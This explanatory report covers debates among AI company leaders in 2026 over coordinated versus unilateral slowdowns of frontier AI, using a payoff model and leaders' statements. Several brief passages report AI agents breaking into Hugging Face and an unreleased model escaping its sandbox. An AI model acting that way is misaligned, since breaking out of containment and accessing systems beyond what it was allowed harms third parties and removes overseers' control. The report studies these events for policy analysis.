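# AI company leaders who reject slowing down, with or without rivals

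## The offer to slow down if rivals do, and what refusing it can mean

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. China has several more. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of these companies publicly debated whether to improve their models more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers, or their governments, agree to improve AI capabilities more slowly at the same time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it.

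Some leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did the same, a position this report calls conditional willingness. They attribute at least part of today's speed to race pressure, meaning that fear of being overtaken makes developers go faster than they would otherwise choose. A leader who turns down such an offer may feel the same pressure but doubt that any agreement would hold, or he may simply want to go fast. The difference would matter a great deal if mergers, market victory or a joint project left only one developer, because race pressure would then largely disappear and the leader's own preference would remain. Refusing to join a coordinated slowdown does not show whether he would develop AI more slowly if no competitor could overtake him, which this report calls the no-rivals question.

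### Why one company hesitates to slow alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers, strategic position and the technical lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

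In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. A company that races gains 1 unit from selling better products sooner. If its rival slows down, it gains 3 more by pulling ahead, and the rival loses 3 by falling behind. Each company that races also creates a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by 2, since a serious AI accident at one would also hurt the other. If both slow down, both get 0.

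| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −5 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B slows, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −5 by slowing. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and both get −3 when they could both have had 0. An agreement that both trusted would rule out the two mixed outcomes and leave a choice between 0 each and −3 each.

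Let *b* be the benefit of speed, *g* the gain or loss from being ahead or behind, and *d* the danger that each racing company creates. Racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when *b* + *g* is larger than *d*. Both companies still prefer a joint slowdown to both racing when 2*d* is larger than *b*. A company with no rival has no *g* and only its own danger to consider, so it races only if *b* is larger than *d*. With the numbers above, it would slow down, so A races in this example only because of race pressure.

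In reality there are more than two developers, they move repeatedly, and they can watch one another, which makes cooperation somewhat easier or harder than in the table. The larger complication is that nobody knows *d*. A company's choice depends on how much danger its leader believes there is, and these leaders disagree widely about that.

### The offer, July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government "support an international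 effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development deliberately.

The list had 1,134 names at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,386 by 19 September. By then, the comments on the *Pacing the Frontier* page included one from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Mowshowitz relayed a rough count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He found xAI conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the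 statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported.

A signature is fairly weak evidence that the signer would slow down if rivals did. As Mowshowitz stressed, the signatories asked for preparations and did not ask anyone to change speed now. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to pace "at some point in the future". Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could consistently sign, and no company promised to slow down by endorsing.

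Amodei went further on 12 September. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as recently as January, Amodei had held that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He said this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is the July episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

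He also argued that extra time for research would be more useful now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause. He thought a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the day about how stronger ones might go wrong. He considered current models good subjects for that research, and thought another year or two of it before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

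His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that somebody independent can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

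Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever others did. The limits on speed are all in the second and third steps, which need other parties. Those steps also carry a legal risk, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. Amodei also said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

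Altman answered the same day. In the reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same access, but he made no promise about the speed of OpenAI's own training. Within days he wrote that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be and that this would be well worth the sacrifice, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press survey of the leaders' positions carried by ABC News.

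Musk also backed Amodei's call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also publicly agreed that Saturday, that Huang had dissented two days earlier, and that Washington and Beijing declined. Supporting the call commits a leader to less than supporting each of the three steps. On 16 September, the Associated Press named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that had committed to the evaluators.

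### What the companies then did

On 30 November Amodei announced a unilateral delay, meaning one that did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement appears in StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security around its weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it). If the model falls short of the company's standards in January, training will wait longer, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

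Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the automation of AI research, used their model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, pointed out that Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

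Both judgements can be right. Losing six weeks matters a lot against a competitor who is two or three months behind, but it hardly delays the date at which somebody builds a dangerous system. In the table's terms, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of *g* and barely changed *d*. Lifland's group does favour a full pause in AI research, and its figures are very uncertain, but the result would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the effect to be near six weeks.

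Amodei announced a second measure that the same forecasters rate more highly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the automation of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. He had compared the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to that of a driver near a cliff edge in fog who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changed the driver's proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h (Häggström, 2026).

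OpenAI has also paused training, but for a different reason. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. On 30 November OpenAI disclosed that in September it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, said the September pause followed a series of safety incidents (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"*, 2026).

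On the same occasion, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They wanted shared standards partly so that more careful companies would not lose out, a worry that appears in the table in almost the same words. They did not say who would enforce the cap. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as one possible measure, but its chief scientist conceded that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores.

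So the simple table is too pessimistic about short delays, since two companies in a close race each paused without waiting for anyone else. But the loss from falling behind grows with the length of the delay, and these pauses lasted weeks, much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

### Four things a leader may refuse

People who say that a leader "won't slow down" can mean any of four refusals. The table gives an invented example of each, worded as plainly as possible.

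| What the leader refuses | Invented sentence | What it implies about a world without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A unilateral delay for a known fault | "We know about the flaw, but our competitor launches on Tuesday, so we launch on Monday." | Nothing certain, because the reason given is a competitor |
| A coordinated slowdown | "I won't sign a pact that lets my competitors and a government office set my timetable." | Nothing certain, because the objection is to the pact |
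| Slowing with no rivals | "If ours were the only laboratory on Earth, I would still start the next training run tomorrow." | He would keep up his speed, though he might still stop to repair a fault |
| Slowing under any circumstances | "No test result could make me wait." | He would keep up his speed even with a fault in front of him |

The second row differs from the third in more than tone, as the numbers from the payoff table show. Imagine two leaders who both reject a coordinated slowdown. One of them sees hardly any danger in AI and would put *d* at 0.2 instead of 2. He expects to get 0.6 if both companies race and 0 if both slow down, so he refuses. Without a rival, he would still race, because he would get 0.8 from it.

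The other leader puts the danger at 2, as before, but thinks the pact itself would leave him 4 worse off, because he expects a rival to cheat or a regulator to take permanent charge of his company. The pact is worth −4 to him and the race −3, so he refuses too, perhaps in the same words. Without rivals, he could slow down without a pact. Racing would then be worth −1 to him and slowing 0, so he would slow down.

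Accepting the offer doesn't settle the matter either. A leader who puts the danger at 0.75 expects −0.5 if both companies race, so he will gladly sign the agreement to restrain the other company. He would still race alone, because he would expect 0.25 from doing so.

The reason a leader gives is therefore more informative than the refusal. A leader who says "We cannot stop because China will not" is describing race pressure, not refusing on principle, and hasn't said how fast they would go if China did stop. Amodei is the clearest case. In January he used the argument to show that slowing was impossible, but by September he was proposing to slow, while still just as concerned about authoritarian states. A leader who would race in any case can also use the China argument, since it is easier to defend in public than a plain wish to go fast, so using it doesn't show that a leader would slow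 down if China did.

A leader who rejects the agreement because they distrust regulators or doubt that compliance can be verified might or might not slow down if there were no rivals. Only a reason about the technology itself, such as a belief that it poses no serious danger or that every month of delay leads to deaths, would still apply without competitors.

Amodei, Altman and the people who signed in July were all talking about a world with rivals, so their remarks don't directly answer what they would do without them. Amodei came closest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. About that last belief, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Without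 rivals, only the second and third reasons would apply. This suggests, but does not establish, that he would keep building at a gentler pace.

OpenAI made its nearest equivalent pledge on the same day. According to 第一财经, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. Both pledges depend on the company's own judgement that the danger has become real, not on what competitors do, so a leader who never reaches that judgement could make the same pledge and never slow down.

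## Zuckerberg and Huang: each company should set its own pace

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published his essay, Mark Zuckerberg responded in a post on X. The Associated Press noted that he named no other company (*Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026, carried by ABC News). Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every developer has good reason to go no faster than it safely can, and can set that pace on its own. Jensen Huang said much the same at a conference in San Francisco that day. Both men accept that a company may have to wait, but deny that it needs its rivals' agreement first.

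A strong argument for this position is that a company offering to slow down only if its rivals do seems to admit that it is going faster than it thinks safe, in which case it should slow down anyway. Zuckerberg made this point by citing a product that Meta had held back for safety reasons: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Altman partly agrees. According to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), he said at the San Francisco conference that it is dangerous to talk of slowing down only when competitors do, and that safety is each company's own duty. But Altman also wants shared standards, whereas Zuckerberg thinks that companies acting separately will be enough.

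### The claims in Zuckerberg's post

Zuckerberg argues that developers have a strong incentive to align their models because people won't want agents that work against them or ignore their requests. He answers calls to hold back capabilities until alignment catches up by saying that trust and alignment are themselves becoming the capabilities that set models apart, and that a developer who neglects them will fall behind.

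In the previous section's payoff table, the company that races pulls ahead. Zuckerberg in effect expects that company to lose out in the market instead. Racing is the better choice in the table because *b* + *g*, the benefits of speed and of being ahead, total 4, while the danger *d* is only 2. If customers and courts impose a further penalty *c* on any company that races, racing is the better choice only when 4 − *c* is larger than 2. When *c* is above 2, both companies slow down without any agreement. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about how big *c* is and whether it applies to the dangers that worry him.

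In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits, and not as enforcing a company's values. His example of a failure is a model that wouldn't help write a letter to parents at a school because it considered standardized testing unethical. A customer notices that kind of fault immediately and can switch to another model, but can't do much about a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be leading developers training powerful models and keeping them to themselves, and his remedy is to release the models widely.

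Zuckerberg also claims that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. Meta itself agreed in August to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, who alleged that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). A settlement that large gives any company a reason to be careful, although this one came after the alleged harm.

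Zuckerberg also calls using independent evaluators best practice. He says that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's models, already uses them in several areas and that other companies can simply do the same. Amodei's position on evaluators is fairly close, although he promised them fuller access.

Finally, Zuckerberg writes that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to commit "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He says Meta has made this commitment. It is the closest the post comes to a limit on the pace of AI development, because Amodei attributes much of the recent acceleration to recursive self-improvement.

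The limit is loose, though, because Zuckerberg gives no percentage in either the post or the essay, and a fixed share of a growing total also grows. In October, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) described Meta's AI infrastructure as passing five gigawatts. If Meta reserved a hypothetical 70% of that for its users, it could still use 1.5 gigawatts for self-improvement. At ten gigawatts, it could use three. In the August essay, Zuckerberg says that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. The 1.5 gigawatts would then do the work of 150, far more than the 3.5 gigawatts reserved for users.

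He also writes in the essay that any developer that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. He argues that Meta and like-minded companies must therefore build enough capacity to "allocate enough to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive" while most of it serves people. Zuckerberg thus expects race pressure from rivals to help set Meta's pace on the activity that matters most for speed. Without rivals, Meta would lose this reason to pursue self-improvement, though he might have others.

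### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg's example of a company pacing itself is Meta's AI agent, Muse. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* describes it as having its own computer and working for its user around the clock. Meta launched Muse in early September 2026, and Zuckerberg says the company had delayed it for several months to focus on safety and security. His post doesn't say what problems Meta found or when it had first planned to launch.

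Meta held back the release of a product for several months, longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic later postponed training a new model, but Zuckerberg mentions no pause in training. In October, about a month after Muse came out, Meta released Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that put the company among the leaders in capability, as Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. The delay doesn't appear to have set back Meta's research very much.

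The delay fits the argument about customers. People give a personal agent access to sensitive information and let it act for them, so a serious security failure could ruin the product. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to get security right, and its caution doesn't seem to have hurt sales. In the October Cheeky Pint conversation, host John Collison told Zuckerberg that, judging by third-party reports, Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app so far.

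So Muse is decent evidence that Meta will wait when a fault threatens its own users. It is much weaker evidence that Meta will wait when users can't see the fault or when it harms other people, because waiting might then cost Meta money with no benefit to the company.

### Why he thinks more time would not solve the problem

The ideas behind the post go back at least to the summer of 2025, when Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work and made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, its chief AI officer. In an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". A month later, he wrote in an open letter about "personal superintelligence" that developing superintelligence was "now in sight", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025).

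Zuckerberg also warned in the letter that, because of the risks of superintelligence, Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. Open-sourcing a model mainly means releasing its weights so that anyone can run or change it. The precaution concerned what Meta would release, not how fast it would build.

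One possible explanation for Zuckerberg's lack of alarm is that he expected something milder than the usual definition of superintelligence, software that exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* argued that the letter showed he either didn't believe in such a thing or didn't understand it. That view is harder to maintain after his August 2026 essay, where he discusses a self-improving system that could gain more power than everyone else combined. By then he was taking the extreme case seriously and still opposed slowing down.

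Zuckerberg set out his main idea in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). He wrote that the defining question was not whether superintelligence would exist "but who will have access to it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026), and he argued against restricting it to a few institutions. Semafor presented the piece as disagreement with the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, but the two appeared on the same day, so the piece was probably not written as a reply. In the quoted remarks, he discusses who should control AI but not how quickly companies should build it.

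In the August essay, Zuckerberg rejects as fundamentally flawed the common hope that researchers, given enough time, can perfect the technology and produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people's values conflict, so any single system would have to favour some people over others, however much research went into it. Safety, he says, has to come from a balance of power in which many people and businesses use different AI agents that compete with and check one another. He compares this to a court, where someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

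If he is right, a slowdown would do little good, because it would give more time to a project that can't succeed. It could also do harm, because restrictions on what people may use would concentrate power in fewer hands.

The argument works against the hope for one benevolent ruler, but less well against Amodei, who wants the time for the more modest aim of making models dependable. A world with many AI agents needs that too. If nobody can make one agent dependable, it isn't clear that a billion undependable agents would check one another for people's benefit. Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so by the time billions are using them, developers will have solved alignment with individuals. But he makes an exception for AI engaged in recursive self-improvement, which he says is by definition pursuing its own goals. He doesn't consider that inherently harmful,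 as long as the overall balance of power favours people.

The comparison with lawyers also assumes that the same AI ability is about equally useful for attack and defence. Zuckerberg makes a reasonable case for this in cybersecurity, since widely available AI can help find and repair weaknesses. He is less sure about biological weapons. He recommends humility, tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures, and says that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge" the strategy should change. A leader who follows that rule would slow down after the first harm, whereas Amodei would like to slow down before any occurs.

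Fortune (2026) reported that some critics derided the essay as fantastical. Yank-Jacobs criticised Zuckerberg for calling for decentralisation with no sense of irony when Meta is one of the five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. That criticism has some substance beyond the charge of hypocrisy. A billion people could have access to superintelligence through agents that run on Meta's machines, but Meta would still decide what the agents are. Open weights partly address this, and on the day of the essay Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. But people who need the most capable models would still depend on whoever owns the large data centres.

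### What he has said about a longer lead

Many of Zuckerberg's reasons for speed depend on foreign competitors. In the August essay he writes that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history, that rivals copy innovations within months, and that a lead of even two months is incredibly valuable. He concludes that any policy that delays American releases, "even by a month", could endanger American leadership. He writes that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger problem for national security than any single issue that comes up while developing AI.

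He then adds a qualification that is more relevant to the no-rivals question than anything in the September post. He says American developers may sometimes extend their lead beyond a few months, and in that case "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". A company with no rivals would have the largest lead possible, so his reasoning suggests, though he doesn't say so, that he would sometimes wait longer to release a model if he had none. He was discussing the time between having a new model and releasing it, as part of an argument about government reviews, and he says nothing about training more slowly.

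The essay also gives reasons for moving fast that would apply even if he had no competitors. He expects superintelligence to bring cures, new businesses and personal tutors, all of which a delay would postpone. He also believes that, in the long run, the answer to risks from scientific discovery is to accelerate science.

Asking Zuckerberg what he would do without rivals raises a further difficulty. He thinks the main danger is a single superintelligence, controlled by one company or government or by nobody. To answer, he would have to imagine himself in a position that he says nobody should hold.

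He also seems to doubt that the market will produce such a position. One chapter of his October conversation with Wang and Collison is titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". This affects *g*, because if the leading company doesn't take everything, a company can survive falling a few months behind, and each can pause by itself. That supports the September post but is harder to reconcile with the August essay, where a small lead is incredibly valuable and a self-improving system could overtake the rest of the world put together. The more Zuckerberg believes in that scenario, the less he can expect a careful company to wait on its own.

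Meta's spending suggests Zuckerberg takes the race seriously. In the same conversation, he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models, and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. A company with that much money at stake can still stop to fix a fault, but it has a strong financial reason to keep the pause short.

### The coordination he accepts

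Three days after his post, Zuckerberg repeated the main point in an interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, which Reuters credited to NBC News. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said (Stern 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*). He said that a developer that sees problems should take whatever time it needs internally, and that there was plenty of commercial incentive to get this right. He also complained of rhetoric "filled with doom". Stern summarized his position as being that every AI company can police itself.

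The August essay is less absolute. In it he wrote that all developers should carefully watch the objectives of self-improving AI and our ability to control it, and that if there is any sign of harmful behaviour, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". He didn't explain what the adjustment would be or whether it could include slowing down. By his own test, there was already a case for coordinating and adjusting in September, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He may not count that episode, because he was writing about recursively self-improving systems.

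Two weeks after the post, Zuckerberg was behind an industry-wide agreement. On 29 September, the heads of several companies went to the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety commitments. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation with Zuckerberg and cites a source who said he had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he then drafted the text himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign.

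According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. They did not promise to slow down. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's August essay, which said that Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He thought an industry-wide version would help too. He is therefore willing to coordinate on how companies check their models, but objects to coordinating on speed. Yank-Jacobs calls the resulting accord toothless. If he is right, Zuckerberg gave up very little by supporting it, so his support is weak evidence of how much restraint he would accept.

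Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July. The statement doesn't directly contradict Zuckerberg's position, since it asked only for preparations. But it also describes intense pressure not to slow down alone, while Zuckerberg says each company can slow down on its own. If Zhao agrees with everything in the statement, he and Zuckerberg disagree about their own company's situation. Neither Zhao nor Meta seems to have publicly explained why he signed.

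### Huang's version

Jensen Huang spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him and Amodei during the same keynote. Amodei spoke first and compared AI developers to carmakers. He said that when a competitor's brakes fail, a responsible company examines its own record before attacking the competitor, and then helps the industry set higher standards.

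Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no need for industry-wide measures. "We don't need any new laws", he said, as quoted in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice".

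His reason was that safety, though extremely important, is an engineering problem. He said companies must make sure their test environments are safe and then test their products (Newtalk, *AI發展太快？*, 2026), and that they can avoid trouble by not releasing anything whose safety they haven't confirmed (정, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, 2026). If a company sells something defective anyway, he said, the market and existing product liability law can punish it (虎嗅网).

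The point about test environments strengthens his position. A rule that only forbids shipping unsafe products would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had shipped nothing. Safe test environments would have dealt with it. It is unclear whether companies know how to build them for much more capable models, and Amodei wants extra time partly for this kind of research.

Huang is right that more money and better methods can sometimes make development both faster and safer. A company that doubles its testing staff, for example, may find faults sooner without losing any time. But his own exception shows that this isn't always possible, because a company that pauses a product until it is safe has chosen to give up some speed for safety.

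Three days later, CBS News published part of an interview in which Huang went further. The interviewer asked whether AI progress should slow down and whether that might affect America's position against China. Huang answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship products before they were ready or deliver anything unsafe.

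Taken literally, Huang's "irrespective of anybody else" means going as fast as possible even with no rivals. But he was answering a question about China, so he may have meant only that America shouldn't base its speed on China's. It's also unclear whether "we" meant Nvidia, the industry or the country. Still, the remark is about as close as either Huang or Zuckerberg has come to saying he would want full speed without a race.

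Huang also sees little danger from AI. In the CBS interview he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%. He called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Someone could agree with his 0% estimate and still worry about serious accidents that don't end the world, or about the 2030s. But a leader who sees so little danger will usually think speed is worth the risk, with or without rivals.

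Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thought Huang's views had hardened. Huang had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were out of control, which Dina considered close to what supporters of pacing want. The two statements are compatible if losing control counts as one of the faults that justify a pause. Huang would then have a company stop once it has lost control, whereas Amodei wants companies to slow down before that happens.

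Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells the chips developers use to train and run their models. 虎嗅网 asked how the biggest winner of the AI boom could tolerate customers using fewer chips. According to the same report, Huang described investment in computing infrastructure as having no upper limit.

This conflict of interest is a reason to examine Huang's argument more closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The conflict may also be smaller than it seems. Amodei isn't asking for a halt, and he told the Dreamforce audience that businesses use perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could give them. Nvidia could sell many chips for running today's models even if developers trained new ones more slowly. It would lose most from a slowdown that limited total computing power.

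### Which refusals the two men make

Zuckerberg and Huang both accept that a company may delay on its own because of a known fault, so neither rejects slowing down in all circumstances. Zuckerberg says Meta has already delayed for this reason, and Huang treats such delays as ordinary engineering. Both clearly reject a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg's objection applies only to agreements about speed, since he helped write one about audits.

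Zuckerberg and Huang probably differ on whether to slow down if there were no rivals, although neither seems to have been asked directly. Huang's remarks suggest he would want AI to develop at full speed and would stop only for specific faults. But he doesn't run a frontier developer, so he would be selling chips to the company making the decision. Zuckerberg does run one, and his record is mixed. He has written that a longer lead could justify taking more time, and he ties part of Meta's work on self-improvement to the need to stay competitive. But he also expects enormous benefits from superintelligence and doesn't believe that extra time can produce a single system that is good for everyone. Without competitors, he might well release new models more cautiously while training them just as fast.

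## Yann LeCun: no danger that would justify slowing

Zuckerberg and Huang think companies will sometimes have to stop and repair a dangerous model. Yann LeCun agrees that engineers should fix faults, but denies that AI poses any danger that would justify slowing the whole field.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025, so his opinions no longer represent Meta's. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of the start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he left after Zuckerberg's 2025 reorganisation pulled his research group into short-term projects and Meta discussed restricting publication. In January 2026 he called Alexandr Wang, Meta's new AI chief, "inexperienced". Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence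 chief Wang* (2026) attributed the remark to LeCun's belief that larger language models will not lead to superintelligence. Meta's current chief scientist, Zhao, holds nearly the opposite view. He wrote in a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* page that leading laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview Fortune published on 1 October.

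### Why he expects people to stay in control

LeCun's argument starts with the limits of large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and power most of today's AI agents. He told an audience in April that these systems seem smart because they handle language well, but are helpless in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The South Korean outlet iNews24 reported that he said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.

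He also argued in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule over people. If he is right, engineers will have weaker versions to study and correct before they build stronger ones.

LeCun also argues that engineers can design safety into the new systems. AMI Labs is working on world models. In simplified form, a world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. By applying the model repeatedly, a system can predict where a series of actions leads, then choose a series that completes its task without breaking a safety rule on the way. In March, AMI Labs described its goal as agents that plan in this way while respecting safety guidelines (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

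For example, a household robot's quickest route to bring someone tea might pass through a spot where a child is playing. Its world model would predict a collision, and because a rule forbids collisions with people, the robot would go around. LeCun said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He called acting without such predictions a very bad way to produce an action and added that "it might be dangerous".

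If LeCun is right, a slowdown would prevent no disaster and would deprive people of knowledge. He has held this view for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. He also joked about the Catholic Church calling in 1440 for a six-month moratorium on the printing press.

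LeCun's argument about design is weaker than it looks, because the robot is only as safe as its predictions and its rules. If the rules leave out something that matters, a better planner may be quicker to find a plan that exploits the gap. Companies are also deploying language-model agents now, while the systems LeCun would consider properly designed are still being researched. His confidence about present agents therefore has to rest on two other claims, that they aren't capable enough to do great harm and that developers can adjust them. He said in Seoul that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can stop language models from giving dangerous answers.

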